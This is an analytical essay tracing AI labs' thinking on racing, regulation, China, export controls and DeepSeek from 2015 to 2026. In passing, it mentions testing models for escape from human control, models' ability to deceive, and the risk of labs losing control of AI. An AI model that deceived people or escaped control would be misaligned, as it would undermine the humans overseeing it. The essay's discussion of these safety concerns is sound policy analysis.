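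With the prisoner's dilemma scores used earlier (3 if neither races, 0 and 4 if one does, 2 if both do), a company does better by cutting corners even if it is certain that the other will cooperate. But if a regulator fines any company that cuts corners 1.5 points, *C* falls to 2.5 and *D* to 0.5, and being careful is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. The fine does not have to remove the whole temptation, provided that each company thinks the other will probably be careful.

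In 2015, the plan for dealing with a dangerous competitor was to hire its researchers and outspend it. Askell and colleagues instead recommended correcting false beliefs about AI, joint research on safety, more openness to outside scrutiny, and rewards and penalties for meeting high standards. They also warned against "unnecessarily adversarial rhetoric about AI development" because it could become self-fulfilling. They argued that distrust spreads because a company that expects others to defect has less reason to cooperate, which makes the others trust it less.

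They thought companies could agree not to compete on safety while still competing on research, so they weren't asking for a general slowdown. They thought well-designed regulation could help but worried that governments might lack the expertise and that companies could move abroad to escape national rules. Alternatively, the industry could regulate itself. The nuclear industry's inspection body in the United States had done this better than a similar scheme for chemicals, perhaps because it had an agreement with a government regulator that could impose real penalties. So even self-regulation seemed to need government backing. This was far from a campaign for legislation, but it gave governments a role they hadn't had in the founders' plan.

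Askell and colleagues cited the stop-and-assist clause as an example of a company trying to avoid a harmful race. But by their own reasoning, such a promise works best when other companies can check it. OpenAI had not published a method for judging whether a project was "value-aligned", so a competitor could not know whether it would qualify and had little reason to make a similar promise in return.

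The analysis holds only if coming first brings a real advantage. The paper acknowledged that this might be false, since companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and often do better. It also expressed doubt that the race had a finish line. The race might be a permanent struggle to stay ahead, in which case a clause about the last two years before AGI would have no obvious moment to take effect.

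### China before 2020

China had already come up at OpenAI before the Charter, mostly in connection with money. In July 2017, Musk forwarded Brockman and Sutskever a news article about Beijing's plan to match American AI research facilities by 2020 and lead the world by 2030. He worried that China would "obtain what we develop", which assumes that OpenAI would develop the technology first and China would steal it. He added, "Maybe another reason to change course".

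Brockman answered with a timetable. OpenAI would remain a research non-profit until the end of 2017. In 2018 it would become a for-profit that also made hardware, and after that a "Government project", which he dated "when: ??". Both men treated the threat from China as one more reason to change OpenAI's structure, which they already wanted to do because of Google, and neither proposed export controls or a treaty in the published emails.

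Altman reportedly took a similar argument to the government. *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan to Pit World* (Landymore) summarises an investigation by *The New Yorker*. According to this account, Altman repeatedly told American intelligence officials, beginning in 2017, that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. When they asked how he knew, he replied, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded, "It was just being used as a sales pitch." *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme.

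These are two retellings of a single investigation, published about nine years after the first meetings, and the official is anonymous. Landymore writes that the official thought Altman had made the claim up, which goes further than the words he quotes. A secret programme could also exist without American intelligence finding it. But it was up to Altman to support the claim, and he seems to have offered no evidence. Landymore reports no reply from him. China's published plan was real, and a reasonable person could worry about it, but the aims OpenAI lists for it are to support farming, manufacturing, homeland security and surveillance, which is far from a crash programme to build AGI. Altman had used the same comparison in 2015, when he proposed his own "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk.

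The same investigation describes another scheme from 2017, known inside OpenAI as the "countries plan". Page Hedley, the company's ethics adviser, had suggested an international body to help governments cooperate on AI safety and avoid an arms race. Brockman instead talked about playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Hedley summed up the idea as "what if we sold it to Putin?" Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would have to fund OpenAI, because not funding it would be "kind of dangerous". OpenAI dropped the idea after some employees threatened to quit.

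If both stories are right, OpenAI's leaders told American officials that China was a rival in the same year that they privately discussed it as a possible customer. People who mainly feared a Chinese victory would be unlikely to consider selling to China. More likely, in 2017 they saw competition between countries chiefly as a way to raise money, and their serious fears were about Google and a careless finish to the race. The Charter, published the following April, did not mention rivalry between countries, and its promise to stop competing applied to any careful project, wherever it was.

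## 2021 to 2023: careless labs as the danger, and calls for common rules

OpenAI's Charter promised to help a careful competitor, and within about three years some of OpenAI's senior staff had left to start one. Fortune reports that Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting too much emphasis on commercial products. A May 2021 Financial Times article, quoted in Matuschak's online research note *Anthropic AI*, cites two unnamed people familiar with the split, who traced it to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

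### Why Anthropic's founders built frontier models

Amodei was more guarded in public. At a Senate hearing in July 2023, Senator Josh Hawley told him that press reports gave Microsoft's stake in OpenAI as one reason for his departure, and invited him to respond. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he did not comment on the reports.

Amodei gave a fuller explanation in November 2026, when he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. He argued that the odds depend on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, so the existence of a careful company could make the whole industry safer. He was therefore claiming that such a company could improve its rivals, as well as being a better winner than they would be.

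In *Core views on AI safety*, from March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it feared rapid progress would set off races that "could lead corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI systems". Such a system could cause a catastrophe by pursuing dangerous goals or by making an innocent mistake when the stakes were high. Anthropic named no competitor, and its account did not require any developer to be malicious or even unusually reckless. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had similarly argued in 2019 that competitive pressure alone could make companies cut corners.

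Anthropic's reason for joining a race it feared was mostly about research. It argued that some safety methods, including its own Constitutional AI, work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, one copy of a model helps train another to follow written principles. Anthropic also thought that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, researchers would need them to prove it. It admitted that building them was a "difficult trade-off", since safety research might speed the release of dangerous technology.

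Anthropic did make some sacrifices to avoid this. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT later that year and set off a worldwide AI boom that Anthropic might have started itself. Anthropic also generally did not publish its research on making models more capable. By July 2023 the company had a reputation for being slow and careful, according to Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023).

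Anthropic began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A company that follows a rule like this avoids being the first to show off a new capability, but stops holding back once a competitor has done so. If every careful company follows the rule, the least patient one determines how quickly they all release.

In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's essay, Matuschak found the argument unpersuasive. He complained that Anthropic had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who would all face strong pressure to go faster, or explained how its actions would affect other laboratories. Amodei's answer about other laboratories was the "race to the top."

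### The race to the top

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) told the Senate that Anthropic's newly released Claude 2 contributed to a "race to the top" on safety. This race works mainly through hiring, because companies that lose recruits for lacking a responsible practice become more interested in adopting it. In his 2026 essay, Amodei added that customers and the media sometimes apply the same pressure. Safety techniques can spread more directly, since any company can use them once they are published.

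The inequality introduced earlier leaves this effect out. Let *g* be the improvement in a rival's chance of a good outcome that comes from copying the careful company. Joining the race then helps if

*w* × (*u* − *r*) + (1 − *w*) × *g* > *c*.

In the earlier example, the newcomer's one chance in four of winning was worth 5 percentage points. If the rival also copies enough to improve its own chance by 4 points, that adds another 3 points, because the rival wins three times out of four. Joining is then worthwhile if the extra haste takes away less than 8 points.

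The new term still counts even when the careful company has no chance of winning. Amodei says the race to the top works "to some extent" for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. But being ahead also speeds up the field, so a company that takes the lead to increase *g* also increases *c*.

The mechanism probably works best for practices that outsiders can see and competitors can easily copy. A recruit can easily find out whether a company publishes its safety tests, but would have a much harder time knowing whether it would hold back a finished model for six months while a competitor sold one, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. That is evidence of restraint, but he does not show that competitors copied it.

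In 2026 Amodei denied that this strategy amounts to "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But Anthropic told investors something rather different in a 2023 pitch deck obtained by TechCrunch, in which it planned to raise up to $5 billion over two years, take on OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* recounts that the company intended to build a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day, which would require spending $1 billion over 18 months.

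In a passage quoted by AIwire (2023), Anthropic said it thought these models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". OpenAI's founders had feared DeepMind because they thought the first company to build AGI might stay ahead for good. Anthropic was now asking investors to back it as a company that might gain such a lead itself.

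This is hard to reconcile with the 2026 statement. If nobody can catch up with the leaders after 2026, a careful company has a reason to rush, because it has a few years to join the leading group and after that it matters much less whether anyone copies its practices. AIwire's report is dated 7 April 2023, only a month after Anthropic wrote about the danger of competitive races.

In Anthropic's defence, a pitch deck is a sales document, and a start-up asking for billions has to promise a large reward. The prediction was about "companies" in the plural, so Anthropic may have expected several leaders who would still influence one another. A careful company also needs expensive models if it wants to study them. Still, Anthropic had told investors that the reward was a lasting lead, and they would presumably expect the company to pursue it. The prediction now looks doubtful, since in November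 2026 Amodei was still writing about "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI".

### OpenAI asks for limits

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, OpenAI also listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that might make it change its policy of releasing models as it built them. It wanted independent audits before new releases. It thought the most advanced developers might at some point need outside review before training a system, and might have to agree to limit how fast they increased their compute. It also wanted major governments to have insight into very large training runs, and expected developers would probably have to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures".

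OpenAI was already worried about authoritarian states too. It wrote that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world, and that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead" could do the same. But it did not name a country or ask for measures against one.

Critics pointed out that OpenAI was mostly promising restraint for the future. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared OpenAI to an oil company that has no regrets about its past and no plans to stop drilling, yet promises to do an amazing job at some indefinite later date. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, one commenter on a copy of OpenAI's post argued that ChatGPT "did massively accelerate race dynamics", which would mean that OpenAI had helped create the problem it was now recommending coordination to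 address.

In May 2023 Altman testified to Congress that AI needed "urgent" regulation, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023). Less than a week later, he, Brockman and Sutskever published a more detailed proposal, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wanted the leading developers to coordinate. To do this, major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how much the most capable systems improved each year.

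They also wanted a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. The new body would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability or compute, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for safety and restrict how widely a developer released a model. Companies could follow such rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then put them into law. OpenAI wanted to spare less capable models from "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", which implies it was willing to accept both for the most powerful ones.

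The three founders gave two reasons for building superintelligence at all. They expected it to make the world much better, and they thought that trying to stop it would be risky and difficult. The cost of building it was falling every year and the number of builders was growing quickly, so stopping everyone might take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. Altman had started from much the same premise in 2015 and concluded that someone other than Google should build AI first. In 2023 he and his co-founders did not name a rival that must not win, and because there were so many builders, they wanted an inspectorate that covered them all.

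### China in second place

On 10 June 2023, Altman spoke by video to a conference in Beijing hosted by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that the science ministry and the city government support. According to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023), Altman said China had "some of the best AI talent in the world". He thought alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, was hard enough to need the best minds from everywhere. About a dozen prominent Americans and Britons took part in the conference, according to ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*.

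This was very different from what Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017, that China was running a secret project to build AGI. But it follows from a fear of accidents. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a powerful system, Americans would suffer too, so they would benefit from helping that laboratory keep control. Someone who mainly feared what the Chinese government would do with a working AGI would be much less eager to help a Chinese laboratory get one working.

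Altman risked little by making this appeal, however. He was on a goodwill tour, ChatGPT was not available in China, and he didn't commit OpenAI to sharing anything in particular with Chinese researchers. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that some experts at the conference thought efforts to separate the American and Chinese technology industries might make cooperation difficult.

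In his written testimony of July 2023, Amodei gave three reasons why someone who thought AI was so dangerous would still build it. He said that the benefits would be profound, that American withdrawal would hand the technology to "adversaries who do not share our values", and that the best defences against powerful AI often involve powerful AI. He didn't name China, but it was the most obvious adversary.

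Amodei's main concern was misuse by a much wider range of people. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. They found that existing systems could fill in some of the difficult steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated from this and estimated a substantial risk that systems would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. Anthropic had added safeguards to its own models, but he warned that "not every actor will behave responsibly". Someone could build a dangerous model, steal one, or adapt a powerful model that its developer had published.

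Amodei therefore wanted new models to pass safety tests during training and again before release. The tests would prioritize national security risks, such as biological and cyber attacks, and could also check whether a system could escape human control. Seven companies had just promised the White House some voluntary testing, but he wanted Congress to make testing compulsory and keep failing models off the market. He also asked for money to improve the tests and suggested that NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards, oversee them.

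Amodei recommended securing the "AI supply chain", from chipmaking machines and chips to the finished models on a company's servers. He wanted both to keep the technology from "bad actors" and to preserve the American lead. He argued that this would give the country "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". His argument matches the result in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model that a bigger lead allows more safety.

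Amodei's answers at the hearing suggest his priorities. When Hawley asked whether the United States should restrict components made in China, Amodei said he didn't know much about that and was more worried about American technology ending up in the wrong places. He agreed that dependence on Taiwanese chips was a serious concern and wanted production to move to the United States faster. But when Hawley later asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately, Amodei chose testing and auditing and did not mention chips.

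Stuart Russell, who would later testify as an expert for Musk, was another witness that day. He had visited China a month earlier and thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat. He said Chinese laboratories had mostly built copies of American systems, and the copies weren't nearly as good. The Chinese government certainly intended to lead the world in AI, he said, but about 40 of 50 leading start-ups he had seen there had state security as their main customer. He thought America's closest competitor in 2023 was probably Britain, particularly because of DeepMind, the laboratory that OpenAI had been founded to beat.

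### Conditional limits, but no pause

In March 2023, more than 1,000 people, including Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month "AI moratorium". According to Contrary Research, the signatories described AI developers as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. OpenAI had warned of an unsafe race in February, and Anthropic had warned of competitive races about two weeks before the letter, but neither company backed it.

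In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained why he thought a pause "made little sense" at the time. He questioned what developers would have done with the extra months, since the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn how to control more advanced AI, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

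He has a point, but it makes Anthropic's early strategy look weaker. In 2023 the company said it needed frontier models because researchers could not learn enough about safety from smaller ones. If even that year's frontier models were like bacteria, they were less useful for safety than they had seemed, and much of the benefit of having them was being ready for later models. That would have been a reason to wait for those later models instead of helping to speed them up, unless someone else was going to build them just as soon.

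A six-month pause would also have given Congress more time to write the rules Amodei wanted. In July 2023 he told senators that he was worried about whether they could set up a testing system in time, and that the country would have "a really bad time" if it had no restraints in place by about 2025 or 2026. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, thought a pause would not happen because companies were in a "gold rush".

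Amodei wrote in his testimony that strict safety standards might well slow the field considerably, and that this was possibly "a necessary outcome". A testing regime would stop only the developers whose models failed, whereas a pause would have stopped everyone, however careful they were. A company that thinks it is careful and its competitors are not will prefer the tests, since it expects to pass them.

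Anthropic applied a version of this idea to itself. In March 2023 it said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an independent organization evaluate its models. The company published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and on 1 November the policy was the subject of *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

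Conditions of this kind let a company tell others in advance what would make it hold back. OpenAI's promise to help a "value-aligned" project had given competitors much less to check. But Anthropic wrote its own conditions and remained free to change them, and it did so in a major rewrite in 2026. A voluntary limit also puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when its competitors don't follow the same limit. This explains why a company that adopted one would also want a law, even if it had no wish to hurt its competitors.

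### Who is careless, and whom the rules protect

Almost any laboratory can say that it is more careful than its rivals. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over its direction, while OpenAI pointed to its Charter, its cap on investors' returns and its controlling non-profit as safeguards. Both companies said their best safety work depended on very capable models. If being safer than the worst existing laboratory is enough to justify a new one, many competitors can start on those grounds, and each may make the others hurry.

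Amodei avoided making the accusation in public. At the hearing, Blumenthal praised Anthropic for using expert biologists to test Claude 2 and recalled that Amodei "may have mentioned" another company that had used graduate students. Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise but said he didn't want to call out any company, because they were all trying to work it out together. This was tactful and probably good for cooperation, but it left the public with no way of knowing which developers were supposed to be careless.

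Independent testing is a good answer to this problem, because an outside examiner doesn't have to take a company's word for how careful it is. But Amodei described the science of testing as "in its infancy", and told the senators that if two companies each handed over an AI system, it would not be straightforward to tell whether either was safe. This applied to Anthropic's models too, so the company's belief that it was the more careful one rested largely on its own judgement of its methods and intentions.

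The companies also disagreed about what counted as careless. In Beijing, Altman said OpenAI planned to open-source more of its models as part of its work on safety. Six weeks later, Amodei warned the Senate that the open release of ever larger models was "going down a very dangerous path", because a developer cannot monitor users, withdraw access or correct a model after giving it away. He thought the models released so far posed limited risks, and he did not object to releasing small and medium-sized ones. But a rule based on his view would have restricted Meta, which had just published Llama 2, much more than Anthropic, which sold access to Claude.

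These calls for rules raise the suspicion that the leading companies wanted to protect themselves, since a large company can afford licences and audits more easily than a small one. Days after publishing his plan for an international inspectorate, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it passed a proposed law, Bloomberg reported. The law would hold companies responsible for how people used their systems. Altman was asking for strict rules on future superintelligence while resisting rules on the products OpenAI was already selling.

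OpenAI's proposal exempted everyone below a high threshold, so most start-ups would not have needed a licence. But a start-up that wanted to catch up with OpenAI would eventually have had to cross the threshold, and would then have needed one.

A limit on growth could help or hurt the leaders depending on who had to obey it. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 50. If nobody may more than double their compute in a year, the follower can never have more than half the leader's compute unless the leader chooses to grow more slowly. If the limit applies only to the leader, a follower that triples its compute every year will have 450 units after two years, against the leader's 400. In February, OpenAI suggested a limit for "the most advanced efforts", which would have given others a chance to catch up. In May it suggested a limit on improvement "at the frontier" but did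 not explain whether companies just behind the frontier would have to obey it too.

Senator Blumenthal warned that regulators often "become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate", and wanted ordinary people to be able to sue AI companies as a further check. Senator Hawley said the real nightmare was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. He noted that Google had reportedly put $300 million into Anthropic for a stake of at least 10%, and that Microsoft's reported stake in OpenAI was close to 49%. Amodei said the figures for Google sounded broadly right, but that Google had no board seats and the relationship was mainly about computing hardware. OpenAI's founders had once shared Hawley's fear of concentrated power and had set out to counterbalance companies like Google, but by 2023 both OpenAI and Anthropic depended on such companies.

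Self-interest does not make a proposal wrong, and people with no AI company to protect asked for even more. At the same hearing, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called for licences, independent audits and safety rules agreed between governments, including China's. Russell wanted a new federal agency that could take a system off the market if it broke certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons. The agency could keep the system off the market until its maker showed that it would never do so again. Amodei said he had no strong view on whether a new agency or an existing one should run the tests, as long as it happened fast.

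## 2024 to early 2025: authoritarian states become the rival

Amodei did not name a country when he warned the Senate about adversaries in July 2023. In January 2025, he told readers of *The Wall Street Journal* that China could surpass the United States "economically and militarily". Altman had publicly described China as the rival about six months earlier. A former OpenAI employee had made the case before either of them, and in far more detail.

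### Aschenbrenner's case for an American victory

Leopold Aschenbrenner no longer worked at OpenAI, and did not speak for it, when he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays, in June 2024. But his chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, makes many of the arguments that Altman and Amodei would make over the next eight months, with fewer qualifications than they used.

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any person, to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. His evidence was the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition fought an Iraqi army of about the same size with technology he estimated was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could produce a century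 of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in AI might matter as much as the coalition's 20 to 30 years had. The leading country might even be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them.

The Gulf War is good evidence that a large technological advantage wins battles. But the argument also depends on AI creating such an advantage within a year or two, which the war can't show.

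Aschenbrenner also thought it was complacent to assume export controls had put China out of the race. China could apparently make usable AI chips at two to three times the American cost for the same performance. Over the previous decade, it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could steal the rest because security at American laboratories was so poor.

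Aschenbrenner's greatest fear about a Chinese victory was that it might be permanent. Past dictators had to worry about coups and uprisings, but a ruler with obedient robot police and near-perfect lie detection might never lose power. He admitted that he didn't know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions and that it might behave responsibly, but he wasn't willing to rely on that.

He called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". The arms control of the 1980s was stable, he argued, because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating, but if a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, one side could gain everything by cheating. He wanted democracies to get about two years ahead instead, and then "cash in" part of the lead if necessary, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment to make their systems safer. A lead of only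 two months would leave them no time to spare. Once it was clear that America would win, it would offer China a deal in which America promised not to interfere in China's affairs and shared the peaceful benefits, and China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that writing like Aschenbrenner's helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe. Later events give the objection some support. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed a government "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence for years, but the idea "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner's essays. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later formally recommended one, though it might have done so without him. Still, an official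 American body was now proposing the kind of project that Altman had reportedly claimed in 2017 China already had.

### Altman's two futures

*The Washington Post* published Altman's article *Who will control the future of AI?* on 25 July 2024. He described two possible futures, one in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI widely and one in which authoritarian governments use it to "cement and expand their power". "There is no third option," he wrote. As evidence of the danger, he cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world, and China's aim, announced in 2017, to lead in AI by 2030.

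Altman's choice leaves out OpenAI's original fears, which were that a single company might control AGI or that a careless laboratory might lose control of it. Either could happen in a democracy. An American laboratory that ignored safety would still count as part of "democratic AI" in his scheme.

He asked for four things. He wanted better security to stop hackers from stealing models, and much more infrastructure, from data centers to power plants. He wanted a clear policy on export controls and foreign investment, though he asked only for "clarity" about the controls, not for tighter ones. He also wanted new international arrangements to set norms for AI, and he said this would require talking to China, which preserved a little of his 2023 appeal to Chinese researchers.

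Altman still raised his 2023 proposal for an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he now called it "just one potential model". The others were a network of national safety institutes and ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses. He no longer mentioned licences or compulsory audits. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* noted a "general undertone" that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. OpenAI was also moving closer to the national-security establishment. A few weeks earlier, it had announced that Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general, would join its board's new safety and security committee (Ma 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat*).

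### The entente strategy

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is mostly about how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty. But he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy, since it would probably make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He therefore thought democracies needed "the upper hand on the world stage" when powerful AI arrived. His "current guess" at how to achieve this was an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organization RAND.

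He sets out the strategy in a few paragraphs, and supports some of its steps much better than others.

| Step | Amodei's support for it |
|---|---|
| A coalition of democracies gets clearly ahead by securing its chip supply, building quickly and denying adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment | Little in 2024, but he argues for it at length in January 2025 |
| The coalition uses AI to gain "robust military superiority" (the "stick") | No argument |
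| It shares the benefits of AI with more and more countries that support its strategy for promoting democracy (the "carrot") | A comparison with Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology |
| Its worst adversaries find themselves isolated and outmatched, and give up competing in return for the same benefits | They would be "better off" accepting than fighting a stronger enemy |
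| The coalition's lead lasts, in an "eternal 1991" like the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed | He says only that this "could" happen |
| AI then favors democracy inside each country | Several arguments, about better health and education, uncensored information and tools for dissidents |

The military step matters most, because the adversaries would have no reason to give up without it. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing, including Amodei and Aschenbrenner, rely on what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage but usually avoid the term. Aschenbrenner at least tried to show how AI could produce one.

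Amodei also doesn't discuss what a nuclear-armed country might do while it is losing. In his version, the adversary calmly compares its options and accepts the better one. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expected "tremendous" incentives for a first strike, especially against the other side's computing clusters, and wanted to offer China the deal partly to avoid a last desperate attack.

The strategy also assumes that the coalition will be able to control the AI it builds. The physicist Max Tegmark attacked this assumption in *The Hopium Wars*, a reply from the same month. He argued that the strategy was against American interests whatever one's politics, because if the United States and China raced to AGI, "the only winners will be machines". If he is right, it makes little difference how bad the Chinese government is. Amodei did want companies to prevent accidents, but in this part of the essay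 he assumes they have already succeeded.

The strategy also requires its members to remain good democracies. When Amodei recommended the entente again in a later essay, a critic in Current Affairs called his view of international relations "shockingly simplistic" and objected to giving the American military such power under its current president. Sutskever and Brockman had made a similar point to Musk in 2017 about control by one person. Control by a coalition of elected governments is much safer than control by one man, but Amodei says little about who would restrain the coalition once nobody outside it could.

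He did call the whole plan "very difficult to achieve" and said it would take "extraordinarily wise decisions", but he was less tentative three months later.

### Chips as the deciding resource

On 6 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, *The Wall Street Journal* published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*. Amodei wrote it with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term.

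Amodei and Pottinger predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. They argued that the first nations to build such systems would gain a strategic advantage, and that whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger for decades, because gains in AI "will likely compound on one another". OpenAI's founders had feared that DeepMind would gain a similar lasting advantage, and Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck had predicted one for leading AI companies.

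Amodei and Pottinger relied on chips to keep the coalition ahead. They argued that China's best AI chips, made by Huawei, were much less capable than Nvidia's, and that China could hardly make enough for itself. They quoted the head of ASML, the largest maker of chipmaking machines, who expected export controls to keep China 10 to 15 years behind in high-end manufacturing. But Chinese companies were getting around the controls, for example by using shell companies to set up data centers in countries that could still buy American chips. Amodei and Pottinger wanted the government to track exported hardware and to let such countries have the chips only if the countries promised not to help China's AI efforts and their data centers met strict security standards. They also wanted the largest data centers to stay in the United States and its closest allies.

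In his 2023 Senate testimony, Amodei put testing ahead of chips. His *Journal* article with Pottinger reverses that order. Most of it is about chips, and testing gets one sentence, in which they ask the administration to "assess the national-security threats of AI systems". They don't propose keeping a model off the market if it fails. They also welcome Trump's promise to cut "burdensome regulations" on building data centers. Amodei and Pottinger were trying to persuade an incoming administration that disliked regulation, so the article may understate how much Amodei still cared about testing.

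### What DeepSeek did to the argument

Two weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have refuted them. It had released a model called V3 in December 2024 and reported that training it cost only $5.6 million. In January it added R1, a version that reasons through problems step by step, and charged very little for it. Its app went to the top of Apple's App Store, as NBC DFW reported, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) described how the apparent fall in costs challenged assumptions about the resources frontier AI needs and set off a debate about export controls.

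If a good model cost so little, withholding expensive chips might be useless or even counterproductive. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published on 29 January, argued that the controls could be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to do more with less computing power.

Amodei's reply, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, came out the same week and began by disputing that DeepSeek had done anything unusual. By his estimate, the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also slightly worse than the best American models, a difference he put at about a factor of two in cost. A Chinese company that was only keeping up with the trend would therefore spend about an eighth of what the American models had cost to train a year earlier. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million,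 which fits Amodei's statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". He thought the real news was that, for the first time, a Chinese company had shown the expected saving before any other company did.

R1 impressed him less than V3 did. OpenAI had introduced reasoning models only in September 2024, and companies were still spending very little on the extra training they need, so for a short time any company with a strong base model could make a reasoning model cheaply. He expected this to end as spending on that training rose to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

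Amodei then explained why cheaper training does not make chips less important. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. A discovery that halves the cost lets a company reach 40% for $5 million. But Amodei argued that better models are so valuable that the company will still spend the full $10 million and get a better one. If one country has ten times the computing budget of another and both learn DeepSeek's methods, both improve, but the country with the larger budget stays 20 points ahead.

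This argument works as long as being ahead is what matters. If the danger lies in reaching a fixed level, such as the ability to design a particular weapon, cheaper training gets the poorer country there sooner, and its distance behind the leader is less reassuring. The argument also assumes that more computing keeps producing better models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, thought the right software might eventually need only hundreds of chips, or even dozens. He called Amodei's dates "made up" and offered to bet him $100,000 that AI would not be smarter than almost all humans by the end of 2027. He also noted that the controls would help Amodei's own company.

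DeepSeek's chips are mixed evidence on whether the controls were working. According to unconfirmed reports that Amodei relied on, the company had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, which was perhaps a third to a half as many as a big American laboratory had. Some were H100s, which the United States had never allowed China to buy, so he thought smugglers had probably supplied them. Others were H800s, which were legal until October 2023, and H20s, which were still legal and which he wanted to ban. Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied with the rules. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its American competitors, so shortage could not explain its ingenuity. That answers Brookings fairly well, but it also means the controls had not yet held DeepSeek back much.

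He replied that the controls were not designed to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips. Smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade, he argued, but would struggle to hide $100 billion. The test would be whether China could get millions of chips, and DeepSeek's success in January 2025 was not evidence either way. In 2026, Anthropic was less cautious and called the controls "incredibly successful".

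### One leading power or two

Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He was sure several American companies would have that many chips, and he thought well-enforced export controls were "the only thing" that could stop China from having them too.

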